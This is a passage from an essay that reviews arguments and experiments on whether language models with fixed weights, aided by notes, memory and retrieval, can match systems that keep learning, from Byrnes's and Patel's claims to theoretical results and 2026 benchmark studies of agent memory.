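Byrnes imagines sealing Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" for the equivalent of a hundred years, with a virtual world inside. He thinks human geniuses would come out with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but language models with fixed weights would not, because they would have to build each new science on earlier discoveries that were in the context window but not in their weights.

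By contrast, he thinks future models might well match the people over a single minute. Hardly anyone forms a new concept in a minute, and in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight training. His claim therefore gets stronger the longer the data centre stays shut. The fixed models should start to fall behind somewhere between a minute and a century, but he doesn't estimate when.

Researchers can't isolate AI agents for a century, but they could put a group of agents with fixed weights in an unfamiliar simulated world for a few weeks and measure how fast they make discoveries that build on earlier ones. If that rate fell steadily while the agents' notes kept growing, the result would support Byrnes. A steady rate over several weeks would count against him, although he could still argue that the hard part comes later.

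### Why imitating a learner might not produce one

A language model's training data contains many records of people learning, so it might seem that the model could pick up the ability to learn by imitating them. Byrnes argues against this with an example from video games. In 2013 DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to play Atari games such as Breakout. For each screen s and each possible move a, it estimates Q(s, a), the total score it can expect from then on. After making a move, it compares the estimate with a target that takes account of what happened:

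target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the player has just received, s′ is the new screen, and the maximum is taken over all possible next moves a′. Because γ is slightly less than 1, later points count for less. The network then adjusts its weights to bring Q(s, a) closer to the target. After a million such steps, a player that began by moving at random plays well.

Now suppose that a transformer, the type of network used in language models, is trained on the whole process to predict the Q-network's moves. Its developer then freezes its weights and lets it play. If the real Q-network continued for another ten million moves, it might discover strategies unlike any it had used before. Byrnes thinks the frozen transformer would not, even with a context window that held all ten million moves, because its temporary activity alone would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes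 to the Q-network's weights. Similarly, he says, a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, but it can't imitate how Joe would change over years of building a new field.

Byrnes grants that imitation would succeed with unlimited computing power, because an ideal imitator could search every possible program until it found the Q-network's own learning rule. But training a transformer searches only what a transformer can do with fixed weights, and picks the closest match.

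One reply is that language models no longer learn only by imitation. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, including strategies nobody has demonstrated, and as training tasks get longer, it also rewards a model for learning during the task. Byrnes accepts that reinforcement learning goes beyond imitation, but he extends his claim to any training method, arguing that the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out.

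Several readers asked why a very large network couldn't simulate a much smaller one as it learned. Byrnes answers that this might be possible in principle but would be extremely inefficient and too hard to find by training. He doesn't calculate how inefficient it would be, and this is the least developed step in his argument. One reader built a small network that imitated a strategy for choosing between slot machines over 50 steps, and found that it continued to learn sensibly up to the hundredth step. So a network can extend a learning procedure somewhat beyond what it saw in training, though a hundred steps is far fewer than a million.

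### Algorithm distillation

A team at DeepMind had already tried to turn one learning algorithm into another by imitation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary reinforcement learning on thousands of small tasks and saved the complete history of each run, from the first clumsy attempts to skilled play. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Training minimised

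L(θ) = −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where θ stands for the transformer's weights, aₜ is the action that the original algorithm took at step t, oₜ is what it observed at that moment, and hₜ₋₁ is the record of everything earlier, including rewards. The sum runs over all steps of all the histories. Because the player in these histories keeps getting better, an accurate prediction has to be slightly better than the recent play. The team hoped that the transformer would therefore learn how to improve.

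In a task called Dark Room, the agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps to find an invisible goal. It observes its own position and receives a reward only at the goal. With its weights fixed, the transformer learned over repeated attempts to reach goals in new positions. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, mostly failed. In a harder task, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions, but the first transformer still came close to the best possible score. It also needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated, although that algorithm ended up slightly ahead.

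*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* offers a simpler explanation. The agent can wander until its context window contains an attempt that ended in a reward, and then it only has to return to the same square. This rule solves Dark Room without any general ability to learn, because the 81 tasks differ only in where the goal is. The critic would have been impressed if an agent trained on Dark Room had then learned to collect keys and unlock boxes without any change to its weights.

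Another of the team's results is harder to explain away. They trained a transformer on slot machines with ten arms, where the odd-numbered arms usually paid out, and tested it on machines where the even-numbered arms did. It adapted nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated. Still, going back to whichever arm has paid is also a short rule. The experiments show that a fixed network can search by trial and error among possibilities of a familiar kind, which is useful but much less than Byrnes is asking for. Laskin and colleagues say that most tasks of interest take far longer than theirs and would need models that can handle much longer histories.

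Byrnes, a scathing critic of this line of research, compares it to watching a friend take twenty attempts to beat the final opponent in a video game, then beating it yourself in two. You have learned how to beat that opponent, which is different from learning how to learn. He suggests a better experiment, in which the recordings stop while the teacher is still mediocre and the student then plays on. If the student kept improving beyond anything it saw, he would be wrong, at least about small tasks. In an experiment that looks similar, the DeepMind team gave their transformer a poor player's record and it improved until it was nearly perfect, but its training data already included complete histories that ended in expert play.

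### Patel's experience with models at work

Patel reached a similar view after trying to use language models in his work. In a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he said he had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. It bothered him more that they did not improve, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

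Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries once, makes a mistake and is sent away. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the instructions become, no student will learn the instrument this way, because playing it depends on the lips, the breath and the ear, which written instructions can't train. The dispute is over whether editing a transcript is also a skill that instructions can't teach, so the comparison illustrates Patel's view but gives no reason to believe it.

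Patel's experience of writing essays with a model is better evidence, though mixed. The model's first few paragraphs were bad, and he rewrote them. By about the fifth it was making good suggestions, so it had learned something about his taste with no change to its weights. In the next session, it had lost what it learned. A summary might not have preserved this, but the scaffold could have saved the drafts and Patel's rewrites and shown them to the model next time. He also found that Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked hard on because the summary of the session left out the reason for it, which a better summary would have included.

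In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also pointed out that AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He reasoned that this would be a waste if models were about to learn on the job as people do, so either the spending is pointless or human-like AI is not close. But a company might expect models that learn better in a few years and still want to sell one that can use Excel now.

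In the same essay, Patel describes a biologist who told him that part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, the next laboratory has some other small task, and no employer can afford a training project for each task. People are valuable, he says, because they pick up such tasks from a few remarks and some practice. He accepts that it makes sense to train common skills once for everybody, but he thinks most jobs also depend on many skills particular to one company.

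This can be tested one job at a time. If a fixed model could tell the cells apart after seeing twenty labelled slides in its context window, it would need no training project. If it needed thousands of slides, Patel would be right about that laboratory. In June he gave a 50 percent chance that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily and quickly as a person. In December he expected progress to come in steps. He thought companies would release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

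### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay in a comment reproduced by the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed with much of it but disputed Patel's view that reinforcement learning is unlike how people learn. He suspects that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, roughly as reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights. Models are less reliable than people at judging whether their own work has gone well, and they learn less from each experience. Greenblatt regards both as differences of degree, and models were improving on both.

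He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's transcripts, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. He didn't think a lack of learning on the job was what held models back in most other useful work. In mid-2025, models still did worse at programming than people who had three hours for the task, mainly because the models got confused or handled the task badly.

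Greenblatt also expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn from experience as efficiently as the best people. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and that training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over three thousand times as many. An AI that learned as much from each operation as a person does would therefore far exceed human ability almost at once. He thought AI would probably reach a very high level by less efficient means, such as practising on huge numbers of artificial tasks and learning each skill once and sharing it across all its copies.

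His argument weakens Patel's claim that something essential is missing, but it does less to support the view that fixed models are enough, because the learning he compares to human learning changes the weights. It also depends on reinforcement learning getting more out of each experience, a trend he couldn't document. When someone asked him for evidence, he said there was no great public evidence of recent improvements in the algorithms, and he inferred them partly from the companies' strong incentive to find them. The trend can be measured, for example by counting how many corrections a model needs before it stops making a mistake.

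### The argument from hunches

In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes testing whether ChatGPT could identify him as the author of an essay he wrote in 2012 and never published. He pasted in five paragraphs, and it guessed two other writers. When he added four more, it named him, but it couldn't point to anything specific when he asked how it had identified him. It could recognise him because his published work was in its training data. Lee concludes that models, like people, have implicit knowledge they can't put into words, but that models acquire nearly all of it in training, whereas people keep forming new hunches all day.

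An agent loses its hunches between sessions because only its files carry over. Lee compares this to hiring a different temporary worker every week, each leaving careful notes for the next. That arrangement would work well for a receptionist's job but would have been hopeless for his 2010 internship at Google, where he needed weeks of reading before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to a database.

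He grants that an AI agent would not have needed weeks for his database task, because models read so fast. But he thinks it still could not do many jobs, because original ideas often begin as hunches. He is often convinced that something is true well before he can explain why, and he suspects the same is true of scientists and business leaders.

This argument is incomplete, because an agent that can't write down a hunch can often save the material that produced it. For example, an agent that has learned to recognise an unknown author's style could save ten of her articles instead of describing the style in its notes. The next session would read them and form the hunch again within seconds. This stops working when a hunch comes from more material than the context window can hold, as with Lee's twenty years of reporting, or when nobody can tell which part of the material produced it. The refund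 agent could reread fifty false damage claims before judging the next one, but probably not ten thousand.

One could test Lee's idea on authors whose work no model has seen. He doubts that ChatGPT could learn to recognise such authors, but he had no large collection of unpublished articles to test this. His belief that original science depends on hunches is much harder to test, and he admits that it is a hunch. One of his readers, who had worked with scientists, said that deep insight is perhaps a thousandth of the job and that most of the work is collecting data.

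### Updating the weights in real time

Gwern Branwen (2026), in *Guardian Angels*, proposes replacing the fixed model with a personal model for each user. It would be trained on the user's emails, notes and past conversations, and would keep training as it works. The essay also announces Branwen's company for building such models.

Branwen thinks in-context learning mostly finds the right answer among those a model already has. The model can use the examples in a prompt to identify a familiar type of problem, even when some of the examples are wrong. If training never covered that type of problem, more examples won't help much. Branwen also considers correcting a fixed model largely wasted effort, because any correction saved as an instruction takes up space and may backfire.

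The proposed remedy is dynamic evaluation, a technique that was common with the language models of the 2010s. As the model reads new text, it predicts each token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts its weights slightly before going on. A training step takes about three times as much computation as ordinary use, because working out the adjustments takes roughly twice as much as the prediction. Branwen would also run several models side by side to see where they disagree, and three of them would need about nine times as much computation as one fixed model. The essay suggests planning for more than $1,000 a month per user. Some of that expense might be offset, since a model that has learned its user's history could be smaller and use a shorter context window.

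Branwen is less worried about catastrophic forgetting, because large models have room to store new material without overwriting the old, and mixing in a small share of general text, perhaps 5 percent, should protect their other skills. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* supports this by noting that developers ordinarily train a language model in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before.

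A more serious problem is that models often use a fact less well when they learned it in fine-tuning than when it is in the context window. A model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that starts from B and asks for A. Branwen thinks this happens because training on a single statement gives the model only one way to reach it. The suggested cure is to have the model write paraphrases, questions and commentary, and to train on those as well. For the refund agent, training on "count the thirty days from delivery" might not help at all with the warranty claim unless someone had first worked out the general point and written examples of it, which is the same work that a good note requires.

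The evidence in the essay is mostly personal. Branwen finds that a chatbot doesn't write like the author even with 100,000 tokens of the author's writing in its context window, and that GPT-3 imitated the author better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026. But GPT-3's weights were fixed too. Branwen blames the later training that turns a model into a polite assistant, and if that is the cause, a fixed model without such training might do well enough. In the summer of 2026 Branwen was planning to train a prototype on about a gigabyte of the author's own text and judge it by how well it predicted recent comments it had not seen. Comparing it with a fixed copy of the same model that could search the same text would test the proposal directly.

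### Training every week or every night

Many of these arguments object only to weights that never change, and occasional updates would answer them. One researcher who debated Byrnes had long argued that in-context learning alone is not enough. He said that taking this view at face value had made his predictions worse, and he now leans weakly towards thinking that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on the results of its own reasoning, will be enough. A co-writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, described something similar in a comment on Patel's June essay. Developers would fine-tune the model every week and later every day, increasingly on data from real work, until a more elegant method replaced this one. He put the chance of flexible online learning by the end of 2028 at 50 percent.

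Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested to Patel that specialised agents might do different jobs and bring back what they learned, which the developer would then train into a central model in batches. Patel expects each additional agent to contribute less, because the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot but the millionth would seldom see anything the others had missed.

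Byrnes would accept regular training of this kind as real continual learning, because it changes the weights. However, he doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train themselves to use them. A reader asked why not, pointing to a recent system that had made progress in mathematics. Byrnes noted that the system relied on software that checks proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which trains on variants of a problem while trying to solve it, also relies on such software. Human mathematicians made progress for centuries without it. Byrnes ended his argument there, saying that time would tell.

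Millidge himself doesn't expect the problem to block progress for long. In the September discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked what technical obstacle would best explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Millidge's default explanation was that models would excel at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment but would not generalise beyond it, and that continual learning would remain unsolved. He called this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.

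Even if Byrnes's argument rules out a model that stays fixed for years, nightly training might be frequent enough. If a concept takes a researcher several weeks to form, an agent could perhaps rely on its notes during the day and train on them at night without falling behind.

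## What theory says about models with fixed weights

Theorists have proved that a fixed model with enough memory can in principle simulate another network as it learns, a point Byrnes was willing to concede. Several of their results are also relevant to his doubts about efficiency and training.

### A fixed model that can run any program

On its own, a language model takes an input of bounded length and, if random sampling is off, always gives the same output for the same input. A computer limited in this way can't do some simple tasks once the input gets long enough, such as checking that every opening bracket has a closing one.

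Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the limit by adding a memory. The model was Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and Schuurmans changed none of them. The memory was a table of named entries, and a short program ran this loop:

1. Fetch the next prompt from the memory and fill in any stored values it refers to.
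2. Pass the prompt to the model.
3. Find the assignments in the model's output, such as i = "42", and store them in the memory.
4. Repeat until the next prompt is "halt".

Schuurmans used the loop to imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program a real computer can, given enough time and memory. The machine has a tape of 0s and 1s, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and 15 states named A to O. In state A, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves one place to the right, then switches to state B if the symbol was a 0 or stays in A if it was a 1. Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each state, in a terse code, and kept the tape in the memory.

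Schuurmans proved that the imitation never goes wrong by checking every situation that can arise. Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29 cases. The model produced the right output in all of them. Since it always gives the same output for the same prompt, it will keep doing so however long the machine runs.

The program that handles the memory is too simple to supply the computing power itself. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) still treats the need for that program as a weakness, and argues that a language model can run any computation without external memory by generating text at length.

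Training a neural network is a computation. A fixed model with enough memory could therefore store a second network's weights there, train them, and reproduce exactly what the second network learned. Given unlimited memory and time, it could match any continually trained system that runs on a computer.

The model contributes almost nothing here beyond acting as a lookup table with 29 entries, and a much weaker model would do just as well if it got those entries right. All the skill would have to come from the program on the tape. If someone wrote a program there for learning to spot false damage claims, the refund agent could run it, but the proof doesn't show how the agent could find such a program itself.

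The proof also puts no limit on how long the work takes. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so Flan-U-PaLM needs about a trillion operations per token. It processes many tokens to move the head one place, so nobody could train a useful network that way. Even the 29 cases took some effort, because Schuurmans had to avoid "if, then, else" instructions, which the model couldn't follow reliably. He calls the model's behaviour brittle and reports that some other models failed.

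### How many learning steps fit in one pass

A network would need far less computation to learn from examples within its own forward pass. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can have the same effect as one step of gradient descent, the procedure used in ordinary training. Gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

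Suppose the context window contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the first number is the input and the second is the output. The task is to predict the output for 3. A very simple learner has a single weight w and predicts w times the input. Its error on the two examples is

L(w) = ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)²

and the slope of the error is

(w − 2) × 1 + (2w − 4) × 2

At a starting weight of 0, the slope is −2 − 8 = −10. With a step size of 0.2, the new weight is 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6, which is correct. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples instead of adding it up, so in their version the same step has a size of 0.4.)

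An attention layer, the part of a transformer that lets one token draw on others, can get the same answer without computing w. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. It then multiplies each of those products by the matching example's output and adds the results, which gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by the step size, 0.2, gives 6. The step size comes from the layer's fixed weights, and everything else comes from the context window.

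The proof leaves out softmax, which real transformers use to turn such products into proportions. It also assumes a linear relationship and puts each example's input and output in one token. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained simplified layers on random linear problems, and the trained layers almost exactly matched the solution the proof had shown was possible. The team expected this to explain only a limited part of how full transformers learn from context.

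In this construction, each further step of gradient descent needs another layer. With a step size of 0.1, the predictions for an input of 3 after one, two, three and four layers are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and about 5.63. Ten layers come within 0.01 of the right answer, 6, which is enough for an easy problem. But Byrnes's Atari player learns over millions of steps, and a network with a hundred layers could take only about a hundred in one pass, which is consistent with his argument. The limit isn't strict, because von Oswald and colleagues found that trained transformers can learn to take better steps than plain gradient descent.

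Writing out its reasoning gives a model more steps, because it makes another pass for every token it writes. It could write "w = 1.5" and continue from there. This works well if what it is learning has few weights. With a million weights, recording the result of each step would take at least a million tokens, so one step would fill a million-token context window. The model would have to write a shorter description of what it had learned, which may not be possible for a skill like Patel's saxophone playing.

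Fixed features may be a greater restriction than depth. To handle curved relationships, von Oswald and colleagues added the other standard layers of a transformer, which turn the raw input into more useful features. The model then used the examples in the context window to determine how to combine those features, but the features themselves came from the fixed weights. If forming a new concept means forming a new feature, this mechanism can't do it, though large language models may have other mechanisms that can.

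### Searches that embeddings can't answer

A fixed model with a large store of notes also depends on a search to find the right ones, and the geometry of embeddings limits which combinations the search can return. Suppose each embedding is a single number, three notes have embeddings 1, 2 and 3, and the search returns the two notes closest to the query. A query near 1 returns the notes at 1 and 2, and a query near 3 returns those at 2 and 3. No query returns the notes at 1 and 3, because the one at 2 is always closer than at least one of them. With two numbers per embedding, the notes could sit at the corners of a triangle, and a search could return any pair.

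Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version of this. Suppose a store holds n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there must be a query that ranks those k on top. Suppose also that each wanted document must outscore each unwanted one by at least 2γ, to leave some room for noise. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

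d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The reason is that each set needs its own query embedding, two of these can't be closer together than 2γ, and only so many points that far apart fit into d dimensions. With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, the minimum numbers of dimensions are as follows.

| Documents in the store | To return any 2 | To return any 100 | To return any 1,000 |
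|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 809 | 7,137 |

The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000. So the limit can matter when a query needs hundreds of documents at once, but it hardly matters when a query needs two. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) concludes that the number of dimensions needed by the best possible embeddings grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The table fits this, since going from a million documents to ten billion raises the minimum number of dimensions for pairs only from 12 to 19.

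Weller and colleagues also tested real embedding models. They wrote 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and what they like, then asked 1,000 questions such as who likes apples. Exactly two people fitted each question, and the answers covered nearly every possible pair from a group of 46. The embedding models struggled to place even 20 percent of the right people among their first hundred results. In a smaller version with only those 46 people, the best model found less than 60 percent of the right answers with its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 descriptions together with all the questions and answered every question correctly. Ordinary keyword search scored almost perfectly on the full set, but its score fell by nearly 90 percent on the smaller version when the team replaced words with synonyms.

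A shortage of dimensions can't explain these failures. The models tested had at least 1,024 dimensions, and 12 were enough for the 46 people when the team adjusted the embeddings directly instead of computing them from text. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, found the same pattern in 20 sets of search problems. They kept the document embeddings fixed and calculated the best query embedding for each question. In nearly every set, these embeddings would have found at least 95 percent of the right documents. The query embeddings that models produced rarely found more than half, even after fine-tuning on similar questions.

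A shop with a few thousand notes is therefore unlikely to reach the geometric limit. Suppose a customer writes about the warranty on a late kettle, and the search misses the note about late parcels. A query embedding that would retrieve the note probably exists, but the embedding model didn't produce it. The theorem also applies only to a single search with a single embedding, so it doesn't limit an agent that searches repeatedly, searches for keywords or reads an index.

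### Facts in the weights and facts in a database

Weights have a capacity limit as well. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, calculated how many weights a network needs to memorise arbitrary facts about N people:

P ≥ (N / b) × Σ log₂ Vₐ

Here P is the number of weights, b is the number of bits in each weight, and Vₐ is the number of possible values for one kind of fact, such as birthplace. The sum runs over all kinds of fact. The network can have at most 2 to the power bP different combinations of weight values, and each possible set of facts requires a different combination.

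In experiments by Houliston and colleagues, each person was assigned one of 7 birthplaces, one of 16,800 birth dates, one of 213 addresses and one of 100 occupations. Recording these four facts takes about 31 bits per person. They cite an estimate that language models in practice store about 2 bits per weight, so each person would take about 16 weights. A retailer with a million customers would need 16 million weights for these facts, a tiny fraction of the weights in a model with hundreds of billions.

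Losing older abilities is a more pressing problem than running out of space for new facts. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned existing models with up to 8 billion weights to memorise between 500 and 50,000 facts. As the number of facts grew, the models got worse at a general language test in which they choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and the smallest models declined most. Models that learned to look the facts up in a database kept almost all of their ability. They learned to do this in fewer than 20 training steps, but then took longer to produce each answer.

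The team also proved that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer questions from a database of any size. It recognises which kind of fact the question asks for, copies the person's name into a database query, and copies the result into its answer. The number of weights it needs depends on how many kinds of fact there are, but not on how many people. The proof assumes fixed wording for questions and queries and a database that is always right. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Tiny models that the team trained from scratch memorised the answers when there were fewer than about 1,000 facts. With more facts, they learned a lookup procedure that worked on databases they hadn't seen.

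Both proofs concern facts that must be stored one by one. In a further experiment, the team made relatives more likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, and the networks needed fewer weights to reach the same accuracy. A network can store a pattern once and use it for everyone it fits. So the case for a database is strongest for order numbers and addresses. The lesson about late parcels is a pattern, and the proofs don't show whether it would be more useful in a note or in the weights.

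### Comparing the same examples in context and in weights

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, compare the two places directly. They measure how much some data improves a model's predictions, in bits, where one bit means doubling the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Whether the data sits in the context window or in the weights, the average improvement is

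gain = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The first term is the information about the answer that remains in storage. Prior repair is the benefit of learning what answers generally look like, which may be why examples with random labels can still help a model. Decoding loss is what the model loses by not making the best use of what it has stored.

If all the data fits in a transformer's context window, no information is missing, so training the weights on the same data can improve predictions by at most the decoding loss. If the data doesn't fit, in-context learning can't use all of it, and training can have a larger advantage. Chlon and Huang tested this on a small transformer that could see only the last 8 or 16 examples of a task. While the examples fit in the window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the predictions worse. Fine-tuning overtook in-context learning at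 128 examples with the smaller window and 256 with the larger one, both sixteen times the window's capacity.

The decoding loss can be substantial even when all the information fits in the context window. Chlon and Huang gave GPT-2 four passages of Shakespeare in context and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the same passages. The fine-tuned copy predicted new passages better by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so GPT-2 failed to use at least that much of the information available in its context.

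In terms of this equation, Byrnes predicts that the decoding loss in his linear algebra test would be enormous, even though nothing would be missing because the textbooks would be in the context window. The equation doesn't show whether he is right, but it suggests a way to find out, which is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same textbooks and measure how much better it does. Chlon and Huang's rules for choosing between context and weights also assume that new questions come from the same task as the stored examples, so they would apply to the next late parcel but not necessarily to the warranty claim.

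### What exists and what training can find

A proof that suitable weights exist can be of little practical use, because training may not find them. Wikum and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial search task in which each request is a set of keywords. A hidden rule picks the right documents according to whether the request contains an odd or even number of certain keywords, so changing one word can change the answer completely. A small network can follow the rule perfectly, but a learning method that uses only averages over its training examples would need exponentially many examples to do noticeably better than guessing. Under certain conditions on numerical precision and batch size, this limit applies to the usual way of training neural networks, which adjusts the weights using averages over batches of examples.

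This result doesn't support the case for online learning, because changing the weights after deployment would run into the same difficulty. A note might even work better here, because if someone who knew the rule wrote it down, a fixed model could apply it at once by calling a program that counts keywords.

Theory settles only the strongest of the three readings of "necessary". If a computer can run a highly capable system, Schuurmans's proof implies that a fixed model with enough memory and time could do everything that system does. Online learning could still be necessary in the two weaker senses, if a fixed model would be impractical to build or would lose to a system that keeps training. Whether either is true depends on how much real models benefit from their notes and how many steps of learning real work requires, and both have to be measured.

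## Experiments on fixed models that keep notes and memories

In 2026, several research groups measured how much fixed models gain from their notes. In the basic experiment, a model works through a series of tasks as its notes accumulate, and the researchers compare its scores with those of the same model without notes. Only the notes carry over between tasks, so a consistent difference in scores must come from them.

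### Rules learned at a simulated bank

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who all work for The Memory Company, tested their own memory system, Spark, with an agent at the customer-service desk of a simulated bank. They used 97 tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark. In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and changes the customer's records. The task counts as solved if the final records are right. Each version of the agent went through the full list of tasks four times, for a total of 388 conversations per version.

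After each conversation, the agent writes a rule of the form "WHEN the customer is in this situation, THEN take this action", with exact product names and amounts. If it succeeded, it records the action that worked. After a failure, one version of the agent learns only that it failed, so it may note only what to avoid. The other version also receives the correct sequence of actions, and the software rejects any rule that leaves out an essential detail. In later conversations, the agent searches these rules whenever it thinks they might help. The comparison agent can search the same policy documents but remembers nothing. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded.

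| Model | No memory | Told only whether it succeeded | Also given corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

Corrections added 10.6 percentage points for Mistral (95 percent interval 5.7 to 15.7) and 14.9 for Sonnet (8.8 to 21.1). Almost all of the improvement came after the first pass through the task list. With corrections, Sonnet solved 26 tasks on its first pass and 48 on its fourth, while the version without memory solved 22 on its first pass and about the same number on later ones.

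One objection is that the agent has already seen the answer by its second attempt. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent still has to recognise the situation. Even so, the two attempts are near-duplicates, and rules from one task showed little sign of helping with a different one. By the end of the first pass, the memory store held rules from most of the other tasks, yet first-pass scores were about the same as without memory. The team thinks this is because the benchmark's tasks have little in common, and they acknowledge that they didn't test unfamiliar types of task.

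The agents also failed many tasks after receiving the answer. Even with corrections, Mistral never solved 65 of the 97 tasks and Sonnet never solved 35, although each failure should have added a rule with the correct actions to the store. Either the search missed the rule or the agent couldn't carry it out in a long conversation. Mistral was also unreliable on tasks it had solved. After a success, it succeeded again on the next attempt 65 percent of the time, barely more than the 61 percent without memory. For Sonnet, the figures were 83 and 70 percent.

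### One model reading another's notes

Tablan and colleagues then froze the two stores of corrected rules and let each model read the other's. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4 to 28.9 percent with Sonnet's rules, and Sonnet's rose from 24.8 to 31.4 percent with Mistral's. This supports the argument in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that a new model can use an old model's notes.

Mistral did better with Sonnet's rules than with its own, even on its final pass, when it solved 24 percent of the tasks. Both models had received the correct actions for every task they failed, so Sonnet may have written clearer rules. But each version of the experiment ran only once, so the difference could be partly luck.

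The bank experiment shows that useful lessons can persist outside the weights. It can't show whether changing the weights would have worked better, because no version of the agent was trained on the corrections. Mistral Large would be a good model for testing this because its weights are public. The team also released the experiment's data and software, so someone could fine-tune a copy on the same corrections and give it the same tasks.

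### Keeping the notes short

The rules at the bank were few enough to search easily. Over a longer period, a store can come to take a lot of computation to use, particularly if the model reads all of it every time. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026) studied this with Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a system that keeps its lessons in a single "playbook" and shows the model all of it with every question.

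Suppose each question adds one lesson of B tokens. After N questions the playbook has NB tokens, and the total amount of notes the model has read along the way is

B × N(N + 1) / 2

With 1,000 lessons of 50 tokens each, the playbook is 50,000 tokens long and the model has read about 25 million tokens of notes in total. If it had read at most 12 lessons per question, the total would have been no more than 600,000 tokens.

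The team's alternative, GraphMemory, stores lessons with links between them. The model first reads an index that has a short label for each lesson and picks up to six. The program then follows links to related lessons, stopping at 12 lessons or 2,500 tokens. It prefers links that have helped before, scoring each one as

(h + 1) / (h + d + 2)

where h is the accumulated evidence that following the link helped and d is the evidence that it did harm. The evidence comes from a model's own review of each answer. A new link scores 1/2, and a link with three clear successes and one clear failure scores 4/6. The index still grows with every lesson, but much more slowly than the playbook.

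Farhat and colleagues tested both systems on two sets of financial questions, FORMULA and FINER. The models built up their notes on 500 practice questions for FORMULA and 1,000 for FINER, then answered 200 and 441 new ones.

| Questions and model | Accuracy before | ACE | GraphMemory | Cost of building the notes, ACE / GraphMemory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORMULA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 85% | 81% | $157 / $24 |
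| FORMULA, Qwen3.8-27B | 67–69% | 83% | 84% | $26 / $5 |
| FINER, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 78% | 75% | $392 / $68 |
| FINER, Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | Ran out of memory | 77% | – / $19 |

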